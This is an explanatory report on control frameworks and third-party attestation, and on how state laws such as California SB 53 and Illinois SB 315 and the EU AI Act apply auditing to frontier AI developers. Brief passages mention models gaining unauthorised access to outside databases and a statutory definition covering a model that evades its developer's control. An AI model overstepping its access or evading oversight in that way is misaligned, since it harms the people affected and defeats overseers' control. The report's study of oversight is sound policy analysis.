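# Voluntary control frameworks and third-party attestation for AI safety practices

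## What controls and attestation are

A control framework is a shared list of what an organisation should do to manage its risks. In attestation, an independent professional, usually an accountant, reports a conclusion on whether a claim or practice meets stated criteria. Companies have used the two together for decades, at first to support their financial statements and later to show customers that they look after data properly. A framework is voluntary when no law requires companies to adopt it, although customers, insurers or investors may press them to.

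Some researchers now propose the same treatment for the companies that train the most capable AI models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, corporate accounts or food supply chains. They doubt that publishing more information would close the gap, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Investors cannot inspect a company's ledgers for much the same reasons, so an auditor does, and publishes a short conclusion that investors can rely on.

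### Two signatures on a payment

Take a company in which every payment above $10,000 needs the signatures of two managers. The rule is a *control*: an action, rule or technical barrier that an organisation puts in place to prevent, detect or correct a specified failure. The failure here is a payment that nobody had the authority to make. The *control objective*, the outcome that the control serves, is that money leaves the company only with proper authority. A clerk who compares the bank statement with the signed forms each month performs another control for the same objective, except that this one catches a bad payment after the event. ("AI control" is also the name of a research field, concerned with getting safe work out of models that their operators do not trust, and that is not the meaning here.)

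Suppose the company's bank wants to know whether the company follows the rule. An auditor needs *criteria*, the benchmarks for judging this. One criterion might be that every payment above $10,000 between January and December carries two signatures from the list of authorised managers, both dated before the money left. *Evidence* is the information the auditor uses to reach a conclusion, in this case the forms, the bank's records and the list. If form 212 has only one signature, the auditor has found a *deviation*, a case where someone did not perform the control as specified.

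The payment on form 212 may have been perfectly proper, since a deviation shows that the control did not operate on that occasion, not that there was a loss. A file with no deviations doesn't prove that every payment was proper either, because two managers who collude will leave all the right signatures. COSO's *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2013), the best-known catalogue in the field, lists collusion among the reasons why no system of controls can give absolute assurance, along with error, poor judgement and management's ability to override the rules.

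### How an engagement runs

An attestation engagement has at least three parties. The *responsible party* answers for the subject of the engagement; for the payments, that is the company's management. The *practitioner* is the independent professional who examines the subject. The *intended users*, such as the bank, read the conclusion and act on it. These terms come from *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for assurance on matters other than historical accounts. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) based its current attestation sections on the international standard.

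The practitioner first decides whether to accept the engagement. The practitioner must be independent and competent, the criteria must be suitable, and the evidence must be obtainable. If one of these conditions is not met and the parties cannot fix the problem, the IAASB requires the practitioner to decline, unless a law requires the engagement. The same rule applies if the client limits the work so much that the practitioner expects to be unable to reach a conclusion.

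Management then makes its claim, or *assertion*: throughout the year, payments above $10,000 carried two authorised signatures. It needs its own grounds for saying so. Under the PCAOB's *AT Section 101, Attest Engagements*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies, management may not rest its assertion solely on the practitioner's procedures, and the practitioner may not step into management's role. The practitioner can word the eventual conclusion as one about the assertion or as one about the payments themselves. (The IAASB keeps the word "attestation" for cases where somebody other than the practitioner does the measuring, and calls the rest direct engagements. American usage is looser.)

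The practitioner then gathers evidence. Under the PCAOB's ranking, information from independent sources outside the company generally carries more weight than information from inside it, and what the practitioner observes or recalculates in person is more persuasive than what someone reports. Drawing a sample of payments from the bank's own records and looking for the matching forms takes more work than asking the finance staff whether they always collect two signatures, but it gives stronger evidence. Towards the end, the practitioner will normally ask management for a signed letter confirming, among other things, that it has disclosed everything it knows that contradicts its assertion. If management refuses to sign a letter that the practitioner considers necessary, the practitioner can no longer give a clean opinion.

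In the report, an unqualified opinion states that the subject meets the criteria. A qualified opinion states that it does so apart from a described exception, and an adverse opinion states that it does not. A practitioner who has too little evidence disclaims any opinion or withdraws. The choice of opinion depends partly on *materiality*, meaning whether the shortfall would influence a reasonable reader. In a set of two thousand payments, three hundred missing signatures would be material, but one probably would not be, unless that payment was very large or went to a relative of the finance director.

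### When criteria are fit for use

The PCAOB asks that criteria be relevant, objective, measurable and complete. The IAASB lists much the same qualities and adds that users must be able to understand the result. Criteria that lack these qualities would lead to poor reports.

A criterion that every payment form use the current company template is easy to check but irrelevant, because it doesn't tell the bank who can move money. Objective criteria are free from bias, which they would not be if the finance director chose which payments count. Criteria that cover paper forms but leave out online transfers are incomplete. A report based on them could be accurate and still mislead the bank, because it could find no problems while money was being lost through online transfers.

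Measurability is the quality that matters most for what follows. Two competent auditors could read the same forms and disagree about whether the company met a criterion such as "Payments receive appropriate scrutiny." The PCAOB tells practitioners not to perform an engagement when the criteria are so subjective or vague that reasonably consistent measurement is ordinarily impossible. It also bars a practitioner who cannot give a strong conclusion for this reason from offering a weaker one instead. The rule leaves room for judgement, so practitioners will sometimes differ, and the PCAOB expects a wider spread of answers for soft information such as forecasts than for hard data.

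Several sets of criteria can be suitable for one subject. In the PCAOB's example, one company might measure customer satisfaction by whether it resolved all complaints to the customer's satisfaction, and another by repeat purchases within three months. The responsible party or the client chooses the criteria, and their source affects how much checking they need. Criteria ordinarily count as suitable if a group of experts wrote them and released a draft for public comment. A company or trade association may also write its own, but the practitioner must then test them against the four qualities and, according to the Journal of Accountancy, should decline the engagement if they fall short. Users must also be able to see the criteria. If only some parties can, the practitioner restricts the report to those parties.

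### Reasonable and limited assurance

Auditors usually provide one of two levels of assurance. For *reasonable assurance*, which American standards call an examination, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion that, for example, the payments met the criteria. This assurance is high but not absolute. For *limited assurance*, or a review, the auditor accepts a greater risk of error and does less work, mostly asking questions and looking for unusual patterns in the figures. The auditor therefore states only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the payments failed the criteria.

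The difference between limited and reasonable assurance is easy to miss in a press release, because both kinds of report can carry the same firm's name and cover the same subject. The IAASB requires even limited assurance to raise users' confidence to a degree that is clearly more than inconsequential. A practitioner who sets out to give reasonable assurance but cannot find enough evidence may not switch to limited assurance for that reason.

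### From company accounts to computer systems

COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, is a private body that five American associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives sponsor and fund. It published its framework in 1992 and revised it in 2013. COSO treats internal control as a process that people carry out, at every level of an organisation, to give reasonable assurance of meeting its objectives. (The phrase describes what controls offer a board, and should not be confused with the strength of an auditor's opinion.) The process has five components:

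- *Control environment*: the standards, structures and example that directors and senior managers set.
- *Risk assessment*: finding out what could stop the organisation from meeting its objectives, including fraud and change.
- *Control activities*: the actions that reduce those risks, such as approvals, reconciliations and the separation of duties between people.
- *Information and communication*: getting the right information to those who operate the controls, and to outsiders where they need it.
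- *Monitoring activities*: checking whether the other components still work, and telling those who can put them right.

The two-signature rule is a control activity, and under COSO's framework it can do little alone. If the chief executive regularly phones the clerk to release money without the signatures, the control environment has failed and the rule is ineffective. COSO divides seventeen principles among the five components and considers a system effective only if all the principles and components are present and functioning and the components work together. A system with even one major deficiency cannot be considered effective.

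The COSO framework gained its current influence through law. In 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires the management of a listed company to report every year on the effectiveness of its internal control over financial reporting. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also attest to management's assessment. The Act doesn't list specific controls. The COSO framework already existed, and the AICPA's attestation standard at the time named it as an example of suitable criteria, so a framework that private associations had written for voluntary use became the usual standard for a legally required assessment.

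Information security took longer. Companies were handing more of their work to outside firms, and Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011) gives the example of a health care provider that sends patient data elsewhere for analysis. The provider remains responsible for its patients' privacy but has little means of monitoring the other firm's controls. Auditors already had a well-known report on such firms, named SAS 70 after its auditing standard, but it covered only controls relevant to the customer's financial statements. Customers often requested it for unsuitable purposes. The AICPA responded with a family of Service Organization Control (SOC) reports. SOC 1 covered financial reporting, and SOC 2 covered the security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy of a firm's systems.

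The AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) sets out the criteria auditors use for SOC 2. The AICPA aligned them with COSO's seventeen principles and added criteria on access, system operations, changes to systems, and risks from vendors and disruption. Under many of them, the auditor assesses whether a control works "to meet the entity's objectives", and in a SOC 2 engagement those objectives relate to what the firm has promised its customers and how its system should function. The AICPA states that the availability objective sets no minimum level of performance. A SOC 2 report is therefore good evidence that a firm has controls to keep its promises, but weaker evidence that the promises were demanding.

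SOC 2 reports come in two types, which differ in whether they cover the operating effectiveness of controls as well as their design effectiveness. *Design effectiveness* is whether a control would meet its objective if people followed it. The two-signature rule fails on design if staff can split a $15,000 invoice into two payments of $7,500. *Operating effectiveness* is whether people did follow the control over a period. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the firm has described its system fairly and designed its controls suitably. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also gives an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout the period, and lists the tests and their results so that customers can judge how much each deviation matters. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, compares Type 1 to a snapshot and Type 2 to a movie, and notes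 that most customers ask for Type 2. As of 2011, there was no generally accepted minimum length for the period.

### Certification, evaluation and consulting

People in the AI industry use "audit" for several services that differ in what the buyer can conclude from them. In *certification*, a body issues a certificate under the rules of a scheme to show that an organisation or product meets a standard. The international information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001 works this way. In SOC 2, a licensed accountant issues a report, which the audited firm shares with its customers. This report is not a certificate, as arc42's *SOC 2* points out. SOC 3 is a little closer to certification because it produces a shorter report for the general public, which the firm can post on its website as a seal. The shorter report leaves out the auditor's tests and their results.

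A *model evaluation* tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves, for example whether it will help a novice write malicious code. An auditor instead judges a developer's claims or practices against criteria, and might check whether the developer ran that test before every release, as it claimed, and acted on the results. One organisation can do both jobs. An evaluation can serve as evidence in an attestation but cannot replace an attestation because, according to Brundage and colleagues, risk arises from the interaction of software, hardware and company governance, and a model can cause harm even if it is never released.

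*Consulting* helps a client to improve. In the PCAOB's example, a company hires a practitioner solely to strengthen its privacy controls. The practitioner should not then issue a report giving assurance that the controls are effective, because the work had a different purpose and a reader could easily mistake the report for an independent opinion.

### No agreed criteria for AI safety

An auditor can only report against set criteria. Financial reporting has COSO's and information security has the AICPA's, but AI safety has no generally accepted set. *COSO creates audit-ready guidance for governing generative AI*, in the Journal of Accountancy, describes advice for companies that use such tools, and the accounting firm Baker Tilly notes that SOC 2 has not formally incorporated any of the AI governance frameworks. Neither COSO's guidance nor SOC 2 gives an auditor criteria for judging whether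 a leading developer handles severe risks well. Brundage and colleagues call even the standards for how developers should work with outside assessors "nascent". Developers grant assessors access through individually negotiated contracts, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

A developer might promise "strong safeguards" before it releases a model with "dangerous capabilities". Like "appropriate scrutiny" of payments, neither phrase is measurable. Under the PCAOB's rules, a practitioner should decline the engagement and could not offer limited assurance instead. An auditor could readily test a promise that two named employees must approve any copying of the model's files off a secure server, just as it could test the two-signature rule. But the promises that are easy to test may not be the ones on which safety most depends.

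The standards allow a developer to write its own criteria, but the practitioner would then have to judge their suitability without an expert consensus to rely on. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to define criteria themselves instead of validating whatever approach the company has picked. That would remove one source of bias, but it fits poorly with a tradition in which the client or the responsible party chooses the criteria and the practitioner decides only whether they are suitable. According to the IAASB's guidance, an engagement is more likely to serve a rational purpose if the people who will rely on the report helped select the criteria. For AI safety, those people would include customers, insurers and governments, who have not yet agreed on what they want to know.

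## What the law requires and what it leaves to developers

California, New York and Illinois each require the largest AI developers to publish and follow a *safety framework*, a policy on how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The California and Illinois statutes call this a "frontier AI framework". Of the three states, only Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit. The laws let each developer decide most of what its framework says, so an audit of compliance largely checks whether the developer kept its own promises.

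| Law | What developers must do | Who checks | Against what |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | The attorney general, after a suspected breach | The developer's framework and the statute's list of topics |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publish and follow a safety framework | The attorney general | Mainly the developer's framework |
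| Illinois SB 315 (audits from January 2028) | The same as in California, plus a yearly audit | An outside auditor; the attorney general | The developer's framework and the statute's list of topics |
| California AB 1405 (from January 2029) | Nothing new; the duties fall on auditors | A state agency checks the auditors | Rules on independence and reporting |
| California SB 813 (criteria due by January 2028) | Nothing; use is voluntary | A state agency designates expert auditors | Criteria that the agency has yet to write |
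| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks | The European Commission's AI Office | The Act, and the Code for those who sign it |

### California's self-written frameworks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, set the pattern for the other states. It covers frontier developers, defined as companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition is limited to incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious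 crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

A large developer's framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten matters, including the thresholds at which it treats a model's capabilities as dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased *model weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model), and risks from its internal use of its models. The statute doesn't set the thresholds or specify the safeguards. A developer must describe how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", but the statute doesn't name any that it must adopt.

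The developer must then follow the framework it wrote. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. By the time it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes if it describes what kind of material it removed and why.

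Nobody outside the company has a routine duty to check any of this. The attorney general can seek civil penalties, including for a materially false statement about compliance. Such a statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. But the attorney general first has to learn that something is wrong, perhaps from an incident report or an employee. The law firm Akerman concludes that neither California nor New York yet has a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer complies with its own framework.

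### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats California's ten topics almost word for word. The General Assembly passed it in May 2026, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and it became law in July. From 2028, every large frontier developer must hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with the part of the Act that contains the framework duties.

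The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied". It must describe and explain any material deviations and give any recommendations for improving compliance. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has designated senior people to carry out the framework and given them the power to do so. The lead auditor signs to certify the results.

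Like an accountant's opinion, "substantially complied" leaves room for immaterial failures. But the General Assembly did not define the phrase or say whether the auditor must reach reasonable or only limited assurance. The Act calls for audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" without naming a standard. As a result, two auditors could do very different amounts of work and sign similarly worded reports.

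The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, but it doesn't have to be an accountant. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the results. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. Those restrictions protect real secrets, but they could make it hard for anyone to recheck the auditor's work later.

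Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If those officials ask for access, the Act entitles them only to a version with permitted redactions. (Another clause exempts unredacted copies in officials' hands from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain one sometimes.)

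A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can bring the case. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest developers.

The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes operate as intended. Auditors call this operating effectiveness. The Act gives them much less scope to judge whether the processes, as designed, are good enough.

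It is also hard to reconcile with the accounting rules on criteria, under which an accountant should decline to audit a framework that promises only "appropriate mitigations". The IAASB's exception for legally required engagements offers little help, because Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor but does not require any particular firm to accept. A developer that accountants turned away could look for a competent auditor from outside the profession, who might be less strict. It could also rewrite its framework in testable terms, which would be a benefit of the law.

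### California's rules for the auditors themselves

In September 2026, California's governor signed two bills about auditors. Neither requires a developer to undergo an audit.

*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires California's Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. This means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. To register, an auditor must submit, among other things, a standard operating procedure that refers to any standards the auditor applies. The agency must display a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

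A registered auditor may not audit its own earlier work for a client, and may not assign someone who held a relevant job at the client within the past 12 months. Individuals working on an audit may not seek a job with the client. An earlier draft also barred them from taking a job there for a year afterwards, but the Legislature dropped this. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence and reporting rules by following their profession's own rules, including the AICPA's attestation standards.

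The auditor's report goes to the client, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it. The report must state whether the client "has implemented and adhered to internal safety standards and protocols" within the audit's scope. The auditor must also disclose the limits of the audit, such as systems the auditor could not examine, and must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Few such standards exist for frontier safety, and where there are none, the client's internal standards remain the obvious thing to check.

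According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the second law requires the same agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", a more select group of auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. An applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and these groups will also help identify standards. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under one of those standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

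Whether SB 813 narrows the gap depends on these working groups. They could identify demanding standards that auditors then use across the industry. But the statute sets no minimum level of safety for developers, so the groups could instead set only rules for who counts as an expert.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act is similar to SB 53. It requires developers to maintain safety frameworks, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the act requires no independent audit. Private citizens cannot sue under it, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes, so enforcement depends on the state.

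Under Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 56 provides for codes of practice that set out the details, and the Commission published the one for general-purpose models in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

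Signatories still write their own safety framework and set their own risk tiers in it, but they submit it to the Commission's AI Office, along with a report on each model. The Code generally calls for independent outside evaluators to test the model, with exceptions such as when a provider has searched and found nobody qualified. It also calls for the provider to review regularly whether the framework is adequate and whether staff have followed it. The AI Office can demand information and evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

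No independent practitioner signs a yearly conclusion on a provider's compliance with the European rules, so this is not attestation. The important difference from the American statutes is that the underlying duty is to reduce the risk, so a European official can tell a developer that its safeguards are too weak even if it applied them exactly as promised. One bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have linked the two systems by letting a developer meet part of its state duties through a commitment to the Article 56 requirements.

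### Two developers who both pass

Ashdown and Birchall are two invented developers subject to the Illinois Act. Ashdown's framework treats a model as dangerous if novices who use it get noticeably further with a hazardous laboratory protocol than novices who use a search engine. Ashdown repeats the test every three months after release. When a model crosses the threshold, the company holds it back until an outside team has spent 200 hours trying and failing to break its safeguards.

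Birchall's framework treats a model as dangerous only if it can guide a novice through the entire process without other help. Birchall tests once, before release, and lets its head of product choose the safeguards.

Both frameworks cover the ten topics. Each company then trains a model that is clearly better than a search engine but cannot manage the entire process. Ashdown delays its model's release for the 200 hours of attacks. Birchall finds that its model is below the threshold and releases it the same week. A year later, an auditor visits each company, reads the test records and interviews the people in charge. The auditor can truthfully report that both have substantially complied.

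If Ashdown misses one of its quarterly tests because the team was busy, the auditor may have to report a material deviation, and the attorney general could seek a penalty. Birchall would not face these consequences for skipping a quarterly test, because it never promised to run them. A cautious lawyer at Ashdown might therefore suggest removing the promise from next year's framework, which the company may do if it publishes the change and a justification.

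Under the Act, Birchall still cannot leave out a topic or make materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. Both frameworks are public, so a careful reader could compare them. When assessing internal controls, the auditor might also criticise Birchall for leaving safety decisions to a product manager. But Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) interprets that assessment as covering internal controls "for compliance". If so, the auditor could find that Birchall's staff lack the authority to apply the threshold, but not that the threshold is too high.

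SOC 2 has the same weakness, but most readers of SOC 2 reports are customers, who can switch to another firm if one promises too little. Customers and insurers may put similar pressure on AI developers, but most of the people a catastrophe would harm are not customers and cannot apply that pressure.

### The arguments over leaving the detail open

The main arguments for the American approach are about when to legislate and who has the expertise. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment on implementing SB 53, describes a dilemma for legislators, who may entrench policies that don't work if they act early or leave society exposed if they wait. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so under SB 53 they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Later laws can build on those disclosures.

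Events since 2025 give this argument some support. The Carnegie report notes that in the year after SB 53 passed, models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, which turned hypothetical risks into documented ones. A fixed list of tests from 2025 might not have covered those events well. Even the one technical number in SB 53, which is part of its definition of "frontier", needs updating. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the law's value depends partly on whether California keeps that definition current.

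Some in industry add that auditing is immature. A 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee cites a letter about AB 1405 in which the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, raised concerns that the industry is still developing and that audits are costly. The Alliance later opposed that version of the bill.

Critics reply that a developer can choose a weak standard without penalty. The Illinois Act prohibits developers from breaking their frameworks but not from writing undemanding ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without a strong requirement for outside verification, the state may enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. The advocacy group quotes *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the source of the state's "trust but verify" motto. That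 report called for independent verification because transparency alone is insufficient, citing tobacco companies that distorted public understanding despite the available evidence.

California's Legislature acted on the transparency half of the advice first. The Carnegie report credits the approach with empowering government bodies to verify what companies claim. In the statute, the officials' means are mostly incident reports, the companies' own risk summaries, protected disclosures from employees and the attorney general's power to sue. These could expose a false claim after an incident or a leak, but they are a poor way to find a control that quietly stopped working. The report itself says that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", and it treats the level of detail in frameworks as a choice still open to the state. (One of its writers has since moved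 to the state office that receives the reports under SB 53 and another to Anthropic, while an adviser has joined OpenAI.)

The argument from speed is a good one against writing tests into a statute, because legislatures amend statutes slowly, but it is much weaker against a shared standard that another body could revise every year. The companies' knowledge is a reason to involve them in writing such a standard, but it doesn't follow that each company should write its own.

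### Proposals for a common standard

California came close to creating such a body. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves the bill's earlier drafts. In the first, the attorney general would have licensed private organisations to certify AI models, and a developer with a certified model would have had a presumption of reasonable care if someone sued over an injury. A later version proposed a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission to develop standards for auditors assessing AI systems. The final law has no commission or presumption and leaves the criteria for auditors to an existing agency.

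Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Such a body could draw on engineers who know current models, and could update its rules without waiting for a legislature. But its members would have an interest in lenient rules. FINRA has two safeguards against this, and an AI body would need to acquire both. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve most of FINRA's rules. Without compulsory membership, a developer in Birchall's position could stay out.

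Congress could make these practices mandatory, but it has not. On 10 September 2026, MLex (2026) described federal legislation as stalled even though California's governor and major AI companies were calling for it. In November, the Carnegie report still described the federal government as grappling with the questions the states had taken up. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary. Virginia, meanwhile, has asked a legislative commission to recommend how to license AI auditors, and its legislators may see a bill in early 2027.

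The state laws leave room for a common standard in two ways. First, Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own Act, provided that the federal text is substantially equivalent and includes independent audits. Second, developers in California and Illinois must explain how they incorporate standards and industry best practices, so a widely accepted catalogue of safety controls would put pressure on all of them to address it in their frameworks, without new legislation. An auditor could then check a developer's claim to follow the catalogue. COSO's framework became influential in a similar way, because it was already available when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed.

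AI safety has fewer ready-made frameworks. In October 2026, the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* named only one generally recognised framework for managing AI risk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology released it in 2023 for voluntary use and is now updating it.

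## What the existing catalogues of controls contain

An auditor looking for ready-made criteria for an AI developer has three main catalogues to consider, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), COSO and the Cloud Security Alliance. NIST has not finished its controls for developers, and COSO wrote for companies that use AI tools, not for those that train models. The Alliance does address companies that train models, but its testing controls leave them to decide what result a model must achieve. Developers' own safety frameworks deal with severe risks more directly, though mostly in language too loose to audit. (Two other standards, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, underlie certificates that companies can already buy.)

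### NIST's framework and its unfinished controls

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is the most widely recognised of these documents and the least like a list of controls. It groups its recommendations under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and describes the outcomes an organisation should reach under each, but lets the organisation choose the actions. For example, an auditor could use it to check whether a developer has a process for measuring risk, but would have to look elsewhere for what that process should contain.

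In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its *AI Risk Management Framework*. This points to a drawback of relying on a government's catalogue, which a new administration can change for political reasons. According to the framework's website, NIST released a concept note in April 2026 for a supplement on critical infrastructure.

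NIST keeps its detailed controls in another publication, SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems. It is adapting that catalogue to AI through *overlays*. An overlay is a selection of existing controls with extra instructions for a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2025) lists five planned uses, one of which is security controls for AI developers. (The project was about "AI systems" until October 2026, when NIST renamed it to comply with an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".)

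In January, NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of the first overlay, which covers predictive AI. The two worked examples are software that forecasts when machinery will fail and software that screens job applicants. One sample control concerns *least privilege*, the principle that each person or program should have only the access its task requires. The instructions for AI would restrict service accounts, the logins that programs use, to "only specific datasets, model artifacts and compute resources".

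To test this control, an auditor would first compare the company's list of service accounts with the accounts on its servers. The auditor would then check whether a sample of those accounts can open only what their tasks require. An account that runs a customer chatbot but can also read the raw training data would be a deviation. Other parts of the instructions are harder to test because organisations need only "consider" them. A company that considered giving each training pipeline its own login, but decided against it, could claim to have followed the instruction.

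The overlays also assume the company already applies NIST's moderate-impact baseline, the middle of three levels. That would be a weak starting point for a developer whose model, if stolen, could contribute to mass casualties. NIST has said it will revisit the assumption.

NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) suggests that the developer overlay could link existing security controls to the agency's draft guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models. If NIST does this, the overlay would be the only document in its series to connect security controls with severe misuse. NIST planned to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. But on 20 October 2026, the project's website still listed the January outline as the latest draft.

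### Controls for companies that use AI

COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) applies the five components and seventeen principles of the 2013 COSO framework to generative AI. Three accounting academics, a managing director at the accounting firm EY and a finance director at Meta wrote it for managers, boards, compliance staff and auditors. It divides the uses of AI into eight types: extracting data, transforming it, processing transactions, coordinating tasks through agents, forecasting, monitoring, summarising, and assisting people through a chat interface. The list does not include training a model or deciding whether to release one.

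For each type, COSO lists the main risks, controls under each of the five components, some metrics, and the records that could show a control exists and works. This is much more specific than NIST's risk framework. For example, one of the controls on automated transactions is "Lock configurations and require multi-party approval for changes."

A company might use an AI system that matches suppliers' invoices to purchase orders and posts a match automatically when its confidence is above a threshold. An auditor would export the history of changes to the threshold from the system itself, select several changes, and look for approvals from at least two authorised people, dated before each change took effect. The auditor would also check the company's chart of duties, since the person who configures the system should not also review its output.

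COSO expects the company to validate its own threshold and does not state how high it should be. This is reasonable in accounting because the company can compare past matches with the invoices and count the errors. In one of COSO's example cases, a legal team used AI to find termination clauses in contracts. The tool did well on clean documents but poorly on scanned faxes, so the team sent doubtful faxes to a person for review. When a supplier's software update later made the scanning worse, quarterly monitoring detected the change and the team reversed the update within 24 hours.

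In that case, people could read the contract and see what the AI had missed, but no comparable document shows whether a new model could help someone build a weapon.

COSO also suggests that the meaning of "control failure" may have to change for systems that give different answers to the same question. A missing signature is plainly a deviation, but one wrong answer from a chatbot may not be. COSO expects companies to set acceptable ranges for errors, data leaks, bias and other qualities, and to judge a system against several of these ranges together.

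The guidance has less authority than COSO's name might suggest. According to KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026), it helps companies apply the 2013 framework but is neither a formal control framework nor a complete set of risks or controls. COSO says the guidance includes "minimum control expectations" but calls its detailed examples illustrative. An accountant using the guidance as criteria would therefore have to agree with the client on which controls were compulsory.

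### Controls for companies that train models

The AI Controls Matrix is closer to what a developer's auditor would need. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) adapts it to companies that develop, train and distribute models. It groups the controls into domains, such as audit and assurance or application security. Each control consists of a sentence or two, followed by numbered steps for the auditor.

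One control begins, "Define and implement a secure SDLC process". SDLC stands for software development life cycle, the stages from planning a system to running it. The steps under this vague-sounding control describe a proper test. The auditor obtains a complete inventory of the models the company built or changed during the period and checks it against the training job logs for missing models. The auditor then selects a sample and confirms that each model underwent adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), a privacy evaluation and a bias assessment before release. The auditor also looks for evidence that the company digitally signed each model's files and validated them before deployment.

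These steps could reveal that a developer never tested a model it had trained. They would be much less useful for judging the quality of the tests, because the control doesn't specify how long testers should spend, which attacks they should use or what result should delay a release.

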